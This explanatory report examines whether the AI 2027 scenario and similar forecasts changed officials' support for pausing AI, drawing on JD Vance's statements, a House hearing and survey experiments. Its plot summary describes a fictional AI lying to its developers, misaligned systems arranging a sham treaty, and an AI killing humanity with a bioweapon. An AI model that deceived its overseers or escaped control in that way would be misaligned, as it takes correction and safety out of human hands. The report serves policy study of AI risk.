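# Do scenario forecasts of superhuman AI change policymakers' support for pausing its development?

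## What are scenario forecasts and pause proposals, and what would count as a change of mind?

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of how events could unfold, offered as a prediction or at least as a plausible path. The best-known example about artificial intelligence is *AI 2027*, which appeared online in April 2025. It is about superintelligence (many writers say "superhuman AI"), meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially every cognitive task. Senior officials have read it, and its authors and other people worried about AI have asked governments to slow or pause the development of more capable systems. Whether reading it makes officials more likely to support a pause depends on the kind of pause and on what counts as a change of mind.

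### AI 2027

Five people wrote *AI 2027*. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked at OpenAI until 2024. His co-author Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo broke publicly with the company, then founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to write the sequel to a scenario he had published in 2021. Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen worked on the sequel full-time and Romeo Dean part-time. Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them engaging. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, Lifland says he thinks this contributed a great deal to the scenario's success.

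Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (games in which players take the parts of governments and companies) and on comments from more than 100 people. They also published separate forecasts of computing power, security, timelines and the goals that AI systems might acquire. According to Lifland, these forecasts influenced the story to different degrees. The computing estimates came early and went more or less straight into the text. The timeline forecasts came late, when moving the plot by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting, so they mainly explain the authors' reasoning and did little to set the story's dates.

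In the scenario, companies release impressive but unreliable AI assistants in 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, and by early 2027 it has automated coding. China, short of chips and falling behind, steals OpenBrain's best model. Each generation of AI now helps to build the next, and within about a year the systems go from automated coding to superintelligence. Along the way they become misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers did not intend. OpenBrain's researchers discover that their AI has been lying to them about research that could expose it, and the news leaks. With China only months behind, a committee from the company and the government must decide whether to press on or fall back on a weaker model. In the "race" ending, they press on. The AI spreads through the government and the military, a treaty with China turns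 out to be a sham arranged between two misaligned systems, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the United States pools its computing power, brings in outside researchers and switches to a design whose reasoning people can inspect. The result is a superintelligence that obeys a small committee, which by luck behaves fairly well.

Kokotajlo and colleagues state that the scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal is predictive accuracy. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project denies hoping for a self-fulfilling prophecy and says it would like the story not to come true. Lifland says they tried to give their best guess on the large points, such as misalignment and the government's involvement, and then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. He recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the specific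 goals the AI ends up with. An official who finds one detail absurd may therefore still agree with most of the forecast.

Lifland says a scenario feels more pressing than an abstract argument and that more people finish it. But when a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked who the work was for, Kokotajlo put being correct first, a wide audience second, and powerful groups "maybe third". If AI 2027 did not sway officials, it would have failed at a goal that Kokotajlo, its lead author, ranks fairly low.

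### The dates, and how the forecast has done

The scenario's title has caused confusion about when its authors expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks). In November 2025 they added a note to the front page saying that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI, but that their median estimates were later. The most likely year can come before the median. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably arrive after 2029.

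*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that when AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's had moved to the end of 2030 and Lifland's to the start of 2035. The project wrote the post because newspapers had reported the change as the collapse of a confident prediction. The AI critic Gary Marcus had already made much the same argument in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, where he repeated his earlier verdict that the scenario was "a work of fiction, not a work of science".

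In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved his median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. The group has since moved closer to 2027 again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of AI research being fully automated in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, lower than the project's estimate. An official who read the scenario in spring 2025 therefore got quite a different message about how soon to worry from one who heard in January 2026 that its authors had moved their forecasts later.

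The AI 2027 forecasters have also graded their own predictions. For each number in the scenario, they estimate the pace of actual progress relative to the forecast, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated an overall pace of roughly 0.65, with most of the qualitative predictions on schedule. They raised the figure to about 0.75 in July. The AI Futures Project's breakdown shows that progress varied by measure. The scenario had AI agents scoring 85 percent on a standard coding test by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put progress at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace, depending on which measures are included.

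These assessments come from the forecasters themselves, and not everyone accepts their choice of measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show it handling far shorter tasks than AI 2027 projected, and that the gap is widening. The disagreement is partly about what to measure, since benchmark tasks are tidier than office work.

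The forecast has so far done better on the technology than on the reactions of governments and voters, which a pause would depend on. In the scenario, China pulls its AI companies into one national effort in mid-2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead concede that this does not seem to have happened, although they judge the predicted gap of about six months between Chinese and American models basically right. Their largest error was about how much the public cares about AI. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no rise, though they now doubt that it was a good measure.

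### Pausing, slowing down and regulating

A pause is a deliberate halt to the development of more capable AI. Proposals differ in who stops. In a unilateral pause, one country stops regardless of what its rivals do. In a verified joint pause, several countries stop, and each can check that the others have. Proposals also differ in when the pause ends. A temporary pause ends after a fixed period, such as six months, whereas a conditional pause lasts until a stated condition is met, which could take a very long time.

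Pause proposals can combine these features freely. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano has called for a conditional pause, lasting until security and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) are in much better shape. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, makes one of the most far-reaching proposals. It calls for an eventual "Halt", a global moratorium on frontier AI until the field has justified confidence that it can continue without risking catastrophe, which it says might take decades. It also proposes an "Off Switch", the technical and legal machinery that would let governments halt AI development if they chose to. An official could vote to fund the Off Switch while opposing the Halt, and a survey that asked only about "a pause" would not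 record that difference.

A slowdown differs from a pause because development continues. When the AI 2027 team later made recommendations, in a July 2026 plan, they called for what Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. Companies in several countries would still build more capable systems, but over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one year. Regulation sets conditions on how companies work. It may require them to test their systems, report incidents or guard their models against theft, and it need not slow them down much.

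AI 2027 has a slowdown ending but no pause ending. In the slowdown, the company falls back and changes its methods, but gains only a few months before it is building superintelligence again. Lifland says the team tried to write a version that would still end well if making AI safe took longer than two or three months. They could not find one that seemed realistic, because the geopolitical assumptions it needed were too hard to believe. This is a problem for anyone who expects the scenario to persuade readers to support a long pause, because it vividly shows what happens when nobody stops but does not show a long pause working.

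The scenario does show China a few months behind at the moment of decision. The race argument is that a country that pauses will be overtaken by a rival that does not, and will be worse off for it. A small lead like this one makes that easier to argue. The argument is strongest against a long unilateral pause. The case against a verified joint pause depends instead on whether inspectors could catch cheating. The race argument has almost no force against a rule that companies must secure their models properly, and may even support one. In its own summary, the AI Futures Project concludes that racing leads to cut corners on safety, but also warns that no American project is on course to protect its models from theft by states. A reader persuaded by that warning could come away wanting to race with better security.

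### From reading to policy

At least five steps separate a scenario from a government's decision. An official has to encounter the scenario (exposure) and find it plausible. Her risk belief, meaning how likely or how grave she thinks an AI catastrophe is, has to change. She then has to favour a particular measure (policy support) and act visibly, such as by voting, testifying or signing.

Suppose an invented official, Ruth Adler, advises a US senator on defence. A colleague sends her AI 2027, and she reads it, including the race ending. She finds the theft of the model entirely believable because she has dealt with espionage cases. She is less convinced by the bioweapon, but she grants that something could go badly wrong, and her estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years rises from 2 percent to 10. Her belief about the risk has changed a lot. But when a pollster asks whether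 the United States should pause AI development, she says no, because she thinks China would be ahead by Christmas and she would rather have a dangerous technology in American hands than in Chinese ones. She supports tighter security at AI companies more strongly than before.

When asked instead about a pause that China joins and inspectors can check, she says yes, if the inspections work. She tells nobody else, because a data centre is being built in her senator's state.

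AI 2027 certainly changed Adler's mind about the risk. It did not change her mind about a unilateral pause, and it may have changed her mind about a verified joint pause, depending on what she would have said before the flight. Someone going by the public record would see no change at all. Someone could just as easily make the opposite mistake and infer too much from a public remark. If Adler mentioned on a podcast that she had read AI 2027 and found it gripping, that would show that she had read it and found it somewhat plausible, but not whether it had changed her view of a pause.

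The steps can also come in a different order. An official who already wants a pause may use the scenario to argue for it, in which case her support came before she encountered the scenario. The scenario has changed her mind only if she favours a specific kind of pause that she would not have favoured without it.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Nobody can observe what the same official would have favoured on the same day without reading the scenario. The best substitute is a survey experiment, in which researchers randomly assign respondents to different texts and compare their answers. For example, if half of 1,000 respondents read a scenario and half read something unrelated, 46 percent of the first group might then support a pause, against 38 percent of the second. Because the groups differ systematically only in what they read, the eight-point difference comes from the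 text or from chance. Its margin of error is about six points either way.

With 60 officials instead of 1,000 members of the public, the margin would be about 25 points, and an effect of the same size would be indistinguishable from chance. Officials are few and busy, which is one reason researchers mostly run such experiments on the public. A survey experiment also skips the exposure step, since researchers give respondents the text to read, and it usually measures opinion minutes later. It can show that a text can change answers, but not that the change would survive a week of briefings from colleagues who disagree.

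In a before-and-after survey, the same people answer the same questions twice, for instance before and after a workshop. This is easier to arrange with officials, but without a comparison group, researchers cannot tell whether answers changed because of the workshop, that week's news, or participants saying what they thought the organisers hoped to hear.

An opinion survey measures what a group thinks at one point in time. It is the right tool for finding out how many national-security professionals oppose a unilateral pause, but it can't easily show why. If those who had read AI 2027 favoured a pause more often than those who had not, the most likely explanation might be that people already worried about AI are more inclined to read it.

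A case study follows a particular official or decision through statements, documents and interviews. It is the only method that lets researchers observe real policymakers with something at stake and follow the whole path to public action. Its weakness is that it has no comparison to show what would have happened without the forecast. Politicians can also credit a story for a view they already held, and people tend to write up the cases in which something happened.

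No one appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigned policymakers to read AI 2027. Much of the available evidence therefore concerns other audiences or other topics, and it applies here only as far as there is reason to think policymakers would respond to AI forecasts in the same way.

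## What happened when officials read AI 2027?

JD Vance, the US vice president, is the most senior official to say publicly that he has read AI 2027. He mentioned it in an interview in May 2025, and the interviewer then asked whether the US government could pause AI development if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. In September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies asked for slower development, he opposed them.

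Some commentators have taken Vance's May answer as proof that the scenario failed, and others as a sign that it worked. The answer is too short to settle the matter, but it can be compared with what he said about AI before the scenario existed and long after he had read it.

### Vance before the interview

In February 2025, two months before AI 2027 appeared, Vance gave his first major policy speech as vice president at an AI summit in Paris. He compared AI to the steam engine and, as Fortune (2025) reports, warned that overregulation could prevent the new industrial revolution. More than 60 countries, including China, signed a pledge to develop AI responsibly, but the United States did not.

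Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes a blunter line from the speech: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." Vance also suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might simply be trying to crush future competitors. According to Platformer, Trump's officials commonly believed at the time that people were greatly exaggerating what AI could do. David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex".

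In mid-May, the radio host Glenn Beck asked Vance whether America was ahead of China. According to Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'*, Vance put the lead at 12 months, "maybe two years", which he said was not very far ahead. He thought that if China caught up, America might never regain its edge. He told Beck that many people think of AI as a chatbot that helps students with their papers, but he worried about AI that would help China develop weapons and aim missiles more accurately. He did not want Americans to bring muskets to a future battlefield where the Chinese had M-16s. He described the policy as "full pedal to the metal".

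Vance described AI as a powerful tool that either America or China would control. He didn't raise the possibility that neither would control it, which is the main danger in AI 2027. He has not said when he read the scenario, so only the Paris speech certainly came before he read it. If he had read it by the time he spoke to Beck, it had not stopped him from calling for full speed.

### What Vance told Douthat

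Vance's interview with Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, followed soon afterwards. Catholic World Report's *JD Vance explains how his Catholic faith informs his political views* (2025) reported on 21 May that the two men spoke in Rome, where both had gone for Pope Leo XIV's inaugural Mass. AI 2027 had appeared on 3 April, so Vance read it within seven weeks of publication. He may have had more reason than most officials to be curious about it, since an American vice president is a character.

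Douthat had recently had Kokotajlo on his podcast. Vance said he had not listened to the episode but had "read the paper of the guy that you had on". Marcus writes that Vance name-checked AI 2027. Vance did not use the title in this exchange, but he almost certainly meant that paper. Douthat said Vance had the gist, then asked whether the government would be capable of taking a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control in some way. He specified that he did not mean "the ultimate Skynet scenario", after the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Vance answered as Douthat was starting to add something about the arms race, which Vance had already brought up.

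Vance called it a good question and said he didn't know the answer. He asked, if America paused, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" Americans might then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.," he said.

Vance did not say whether the government should pause, and Douthat had asked only whether it would be able to. Vance worried specifically about a unilateral pause and offered no opinion on one that China had joined. Anyone designing a verified joint pause would have to begin with the same question about China. His answer therefore cannot fairly be counted as either support or opposition.

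Vance's fear that China would end up ruling Americans through AI is much closer to what he had told Beck about falling behind. It does not come from AI 2027, since neither ending has that outcome.

### Did the scenario fail?

People worried about AI were pleased at first that Vance had read *AI 2027* at all. Zvi Mowshowitz called this a "surprise, in a good way!" in *AI #117*.

The blogger SE Gyges drew the opposite lesson, arguing that if AI 2027 was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously, it had failed completely, because Vance still thought a pause might harm America in an arms race. Gyges blamed the storytelling. A contest with a Chinese company drives most of the plot, and the rewriting that made the scenario entertaining also made the thriller more prominent than the warning. Gyges thought only readers who already care a great deal about AI safety would come away thinking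 it was the main point. Gyges also objected that the Chinese AI is always misaligned, while the American AI at least has a chance of being aligned. A reader could easily conclude that making AI safe and beating China are the same task.

A reader who defended the scenario replied that Gyges had ignored policymakers' starting point. American policymakers have thought in terms of competition with China for more than a decade, the reader argued, and they usually respond to a new technology by going faster. Most of them have treated AI, like drones, as another field in which America has to lead, so a vice president who doesn't dismiss a pause when asked about one has already moved some way from that position. The reader also thought it reasonable of Vance to ask what China would do, and pointed out that the race predated AI 2027. Gyges answered that a pause "loses 100 times out of 100" when policymakers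 are asked to choose between it and beating China, and that someone who wanted to turn officials against regulation would present the choice in exactly this way.

The defender is right about where the race argument came from. In Paris, before the scenario existed, Vance was already talking about who would win at AI, so AI 2027 cannot have given him the idea, though it may have strengthened his belief in it. Gyges has a better point about how the story is told. A reader who wonders whether China would stop too finds no example in it of a pause that China joins.

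But the claim that Vance had changed his view is also weakly supported. It assumes that he began with Washington's usual attitude, and nobody knows whether he did. Douthat brought up a pause, and he tied it to AI getting out of control, which Vance had not discussed in Paris or with Beck. Vance might have given the same answer in January if asked the same question, and "I don't know" is an easy answer for a politician to give to a hypothetical.

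A better test came later, when the hypothetical began to look real.

### Vance in 2026

Little changed in public at first. In July 2025 the administration presented its AI Action Plan, and Vance was interviewed at an event to promote it, which Fortune (2025) reports was called "Winning the AI Race".

By May 2026 the White House was considering more oversight of AI. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes plans for an executive order to set up a working group of technology executives and officials, with formal government review of new models as one option. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to have the power to block their release. A White House official dismissed talk of possible orders as speculation. Platformer attributes the administration's rethinking to the arrival of a new frontier model, one of the most capable systems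 of its time. If this is right, a system that officials could see working moved them further than a story about a future one had. Even so, the reviews and early access they were considering fall far short of a pause.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that people could lose control of AI and that companies should develop it more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. President Trump rejected the idea the next day. On 15 September Vance told Americans they "should not be scared" and compared the companies' request for regulation to a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report relaying the American broadcaster CBS, adds that Vance accepted that AI brings risks as well as benefits and said the administration wanted any regulation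 to be careful. But he found it strange that so many leading AI companies were begging the government to regulate them. He also said that America had to stay in the lead.

The "Trojan horse" is the suspicion Vance had voiced in Paris, that companies ask for rules to shut out competitors. He held it before he read AI 2027 and still held it 16 months later. China is only part of his case, because he would still have a reason to distrust a slowdown that OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for even if inspectors could prove that China had stopped.

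Vance did sound more concerned about AI itself over the following days. On 18 September, CBN News' *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (2026), a story about AI programs behaving unexpectedly, reported that he had warned of "Frankenstein". Blaze Media's *JD Vance to Steve Deace* (2026) then quoted him telling Deace, a conservative host, that he gets "a little worried" when technology companies announce they have lost control of their tools.

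This is close to the situation that Douthat had asked Vance to imagine. In May 2025, Vance had been unsure whether the government could pause if AI got out of control. In September 2026, with companies saying something like this was happening, he proposed a different remedy. He told Deace that the solution was to hold the companies accountable, without giving them "regulatory protection" or allowing regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to suit itself.

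On 1 December, Vance told an audience at Samford University in Alabama that "superintelligence, I really believe, will be just fine" so long as man controls the robots and not the other way around, according to The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*. He was probably talking about AI in general, because Trump had ordered federal agencies in late September to say "superintelligence" instead of "AI". The Russian technology site CNews reports in *Вице-президент США* (2026) that Vance also warned of extreme inequality and said robots could turn Americans into wage slaves in their own country.

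Vance asked Congress for a law to protect free speech, a departure from his warnings in Paris about overregulation. But the law would not address the loss of control that AI 2027 describes.

Vance said he had read AI 2027, but the evidence that it changed his beliefs about risk is weak. In September 2026 he talked about companies losing control, which he had not done in Paris. By then the companies were saying it themselves, which is a simpler explanation than a scenario he had read the previous spring. Before reading it, he opposed regulation that might hold the industry back, and afterward he opposed slowing development.

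Vance may view a pause more favorably in private than he can say, since a vice president rarely contradicts his president in public and Trump had rejected a slowdown two days before Vance spoke. Still, Gyges seems to have been right that AI 2027 did not win Vance over, though probably wrong about why, because the objections Vance gives are mostly ones he had before he started reading it.

### Other officials and Congress

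Marcus writes that another White House official, senior policy adviser Sriram Krishnan, was furious when the scenario's timeline slipped and felt deceived. Marcus had been attacking the scenario for months and may have enjoyed the reaction, and Krishnan's anger doesn't show that he ever believed the forecast. But the episode points to a risk of attaching dates to a warning. An official who remembers only the year in the title may treat a later forecast as a reason to ignore the rest of the warning.

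Congress discussed loss of control over AI on 25 June 2025, about a month after the Douthat interview. The House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI policy official who now represented the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, described two races to the committee. The first is the contest with China for economic and military advantage, which he wanted America to win. The second is a race to build superintelligence that nobody can control, which he said no country would win.

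Beall's distinction lets a China hawk worry about superintelligence without giving up on competition. A member of the committee could support export controls on chips, faster military adoption of AI and an agreement with China on superintelligence at the same time. Vance conflated the two races in his answer to Douthat. When asked about AI getting out of control, a danger of the second race, he replied with the danger of falling behind in the first.

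Some members took up Beall's second race. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether a loss of control by any country, including America, could give rise to an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values. Tokuda's question and Krishnamoorthi's bill could both have come about without AI 2027, although they fit its themes. Beall had put the idea to the members that day, and researchers had been warning politicians about loss of control for years. To show that AI 2027 mattered, a member or staffer would have to name it and say what it had changed.

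In these sources, the clearest call for a pause by a member of Congress came later and followed a text other than AI 2027. In "Superintelligence is Arriving", an essay published on 22 November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, reposted the essay and said that Congress's top priority must be to rein in the leading AI companies, "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence.

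Ansari did in public what Vance has never done, and the text she shared was a warning from Wang, a senior person at an AI company. But Wang probably didn't persuade her. She asked how many more warnings from leading scientists and engineers lawmakers would need before they acted, which suggests she had made up her mind some time before.

### A scenario that argued for racing

Ten months before AI 2027 came out, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays that made many of the same predictions. He argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible, that AI would then automate AI research, and that superintelligence would follow soon after. He also warned that American companies were doing far too little to stop China from stealing their models.

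However, he advised America to win the race to superintelligence, which he thought would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage. He expected the government to take over the effort in a project comparable to the building of the atomic bomb. He took the risk of losing control seriously, but he thought a comfortable lead over China would give America time to work on safety before it had to go further. Someone who accepted almost all the predictions in both *Situational Awareness* and AI 2027 could still finish the first wanting to speed up and the second afraid to.

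The essays quickly found prominent readers. Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, recommended them on social media in September 2024. In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report, and the leading recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. The commission wanted Congress to give AI, cloud and data centre companies long-term contracts and funding, and the Pentagon to give the project's supplies the highest priority.

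On timing alone, *Situational Awareness* looks much more influential than AI 2027. Five months after Aschenbrenner published it, an advisory commission that Congress had set up to study the threat from China called for something very close to the project he proposed. No comparable body took up a pause after AI 2027. But the comparison is unfair to AI 2027 in one respect, because Aschenbrenner was asking Washington to do more of what it already wanted to do, and the commission needed little persuading that America should get to a powerful technology first.

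Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission, had already co-founded Hill and Valley, a coalition of legislators and technology investors that later co-hosted the "Winning the AI Race" event at which Vance appeared. Aschenbrenner may have given people like Helberg a date and a vivid name for their programme, but he probably did not make them want to race, just as AI 2027 did not make Vance want to.

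## Have experiments shown that AI scenarios change support for a pause?

No one appears to have run an experiment on policymakers with AI 2027 or a similar scenario. Researchers have given headlines, talks, arguments and short stories about AI to other people, mostly members of the public, and have usually asked how worried they are. Participants often became somewhat more worried, but hardly any researchers asked whether they also wanted AI development to stop.

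### Stories sent to legislators

The closest test with serving politicians was an experiment in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices received a story, such as one about growing competition between the United States and China or one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others received expert information with a fact sheet. A control group received only background on the think tank.

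The stories raised engagement by 34 percent over the control group and the expert information raised it by 28 percent, so the two worked about equally well. Offices counted as engaged if they clicked on a link, or registered for or attended a webinar. These are relative increases. If 3 in 100 control offices had engaged, about 4 in 100 would have done so after a story.

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) adds that legislators of both parties responded as much to messages about social and ethical harm as to messages about economics and geopolitics. Messages about competition with China were not especially effective, which is mildly surprising given how Vance and the House committee on China talk about AI. But state legislators don't run foreign policy, and a click shows only that someone in the office was curious. The experiment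 is good evidence that a story can bring AI to a politician's attention, as AI 2027 did with Vance.

### Imagining a crisis with China

A much smaller experiment included a question about a pause, but it measured how likely participants thought one was, not whether they supported it. A researcher studying how to reduce conflict in AI arms races recruited 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is often discussed. About half of them, chosen at random, first imagined being president of the United States. In the scenario, advisers tell the president that a Chinese AI has begun rapidly improving itself, and that China will give it control of its systems, including the military, within days or weeks. The advisers unanimously recommend an immediate military strike. These participants decided whether to authorise it (38 percent did), then estimated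 how likely various kinds of cooperation between America and China were in the next hundred years.

Those who had been through the crisis put the chance of a robust mutual pause at 19 percent, compared with 13 percent among the others. Their estimates for the other three kinds of cooperation, such as mutual inspection of laboratories, were 5 to 9 percentage points higher. A combined test of all four questions gave a p-value of 0.040, meaning that if the crisis had no effect, differences at least this large would occur about 4 times in 100.

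Even if the 6-point difference is real, it measures how likely people think a pause is, not whether they support one. A senator who fears any treaty with Beijing might read about the crisis, conclude that a frightened president would sign one, and double her estimate of a pause while campaigning against it. The difference may well be due to chance. With about 20 people in each group, and assuming the figures are averages, a single participant answering 90 percent instead of 10 would move the group's figure by about 4 points.

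Two later experiments, with 39 and 40 Americans, measured attitudes, which are the better measure. In one, participants considered whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligence, and most concluded that nobody should have it. In the other, participants faced a crisis much like the one above. Neither exercise significantly changed participants' attitudes to international cooperation.

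Agreement was so high that it had little room to rise. On a scale from 1 to 7, it averaged above 6 for the statement that no single country should have sole control of superintelligent AI, and between 5.6 and 6.1 for the statement that a joint international project would be better than a race. Both statements are easy to accept. As one commenter pointed out, people would probably object to a single country having sole control of anything.

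In the crisis, 90 percent of conservatives authorised the strike, compared with 20 percent of liberals, but the two groups' attitudes to cooperation were statistically indistinguishable. Most of the conservatives were evidently willing to attack China over its AI and also preferred a joint project to a race. If officials respond similarly, a vivid story about a Chinese superintelligence could produce support for either a treaty or an air strike, depending on which one the president's advisers propose.

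### How much beliefs about risk move

The largest experiments used headlines. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three of them in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and reported the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants saw five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI's threat to human survival, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the style wouldn't vary.

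The headlines about survival raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale the rise was about 0.3, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. The effect is small, but participants read only five headlines, whereas AI 2027 takes a good part of an afternoon to read.

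Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and found no consistent sign that it does. People who had read about extinction still worried about these immediate harms and thought them more likely than extinction. An official who takes AI 2027 seriously need not lose interest in ordinary AI regulation, and may still consider it more urgent.

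A Harvard audience heard a longer argument in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a global halt, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people attended. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analyses the responses of the 89 who answered the same questions before and after.

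Participants estimated twice how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 percent to 70, but people were choosing among seven ranges, so it moved up by only one range. The mean rose less, from 50.5 percent to 56.9. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one.

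The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had previously heard a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and their average rose by 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Two people are far too few to show that experts resist such arguments. Still, the overall pattern fits common sense and suggests that an official new to the subject would be easier to persuade than one who has heard about it for years.

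Kestin and Soares had no control group, and they acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to report more worry, though the polling was anonymous. The audience was also unusual. Even before Soares spoke, its members thought human extinction or something close to it was about as likely as not.

Nobody asked that audience about a pause. The closest question was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and agreement rose from 93 to 96 percent. People can agree with this and still oppose a pause. The wording comes from a public statement of May 2023 whose signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all of whom went on building more capable systems.

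### What counterarguments do

At Harvard, the average estimate rose even though Kestin had raised objections, but in a rougher set of polls, objections seem to have reversed the effect. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* recounts how AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed about 570 people in four rounds. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or a substantial loss of human power, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again.

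In the first round, counterarguments appeared under each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Many of those who lowered theirs said they found the argument fairly compelling. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. In the main round of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimates and 15 percent lowered them, and the average rise was about 1.3 percent.

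The comparison is loose because the rounds took place at different times and the first had only 40 people. If it holds, it matters more for officials than for most readers, because a policymaker who brings up AI 2027 at work will soon hear objections that a member of the public might never hear. She will also hear the race argument, which these polls did not include and which could lower her support for the policy without changing her belief about the risk.

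AI Impacts also included a decoy. Like the others, it was introduced as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It was the third worst of the eleven at raising people's estimates, yet they rated it the third most compelling. Some people evidently find a text compelling because it is presented as an argument. Any study that only asks readers whether a text affected them will have some of this bias.

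### A scenario against other texts

One experiment used part of a well-known forecast. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Each read one of four short texts, assigned at random: an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a piece by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's older warning about technology, or a WIRED article about AI that didn't discuss existential risk. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, including one that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated.

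Concern rose slightly, but Field could not show that any of the readings had an effect. Readers responded to Aschenbrenner's vivid near-future story much as they did to the WIRED article, and they found Russell's piece the most convincing of the four. Field takes the results as a sign that experts hold coherent worldviews that a few pages will not change. He may be right, but the experiment was too small to tell. Only 87 people continued past the reading, roughly 22 for each text, which is too few to detect anything but a very large change.

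The comments are more informative. Field asked readers what they had found implausible, and one answered, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Two others objected to extrapolating from past trends, which one compared to assuming that transistors will shrink forever. AI 2027 relies on both narrative and extrapolation, so it would probably annoy the same people. A fourth reader answered the question about plausibility with the race argument, complaining that the United States was imposing restrictions on AI while enemy nations were overtaking it. Vance responded to Douthat in much the same way.

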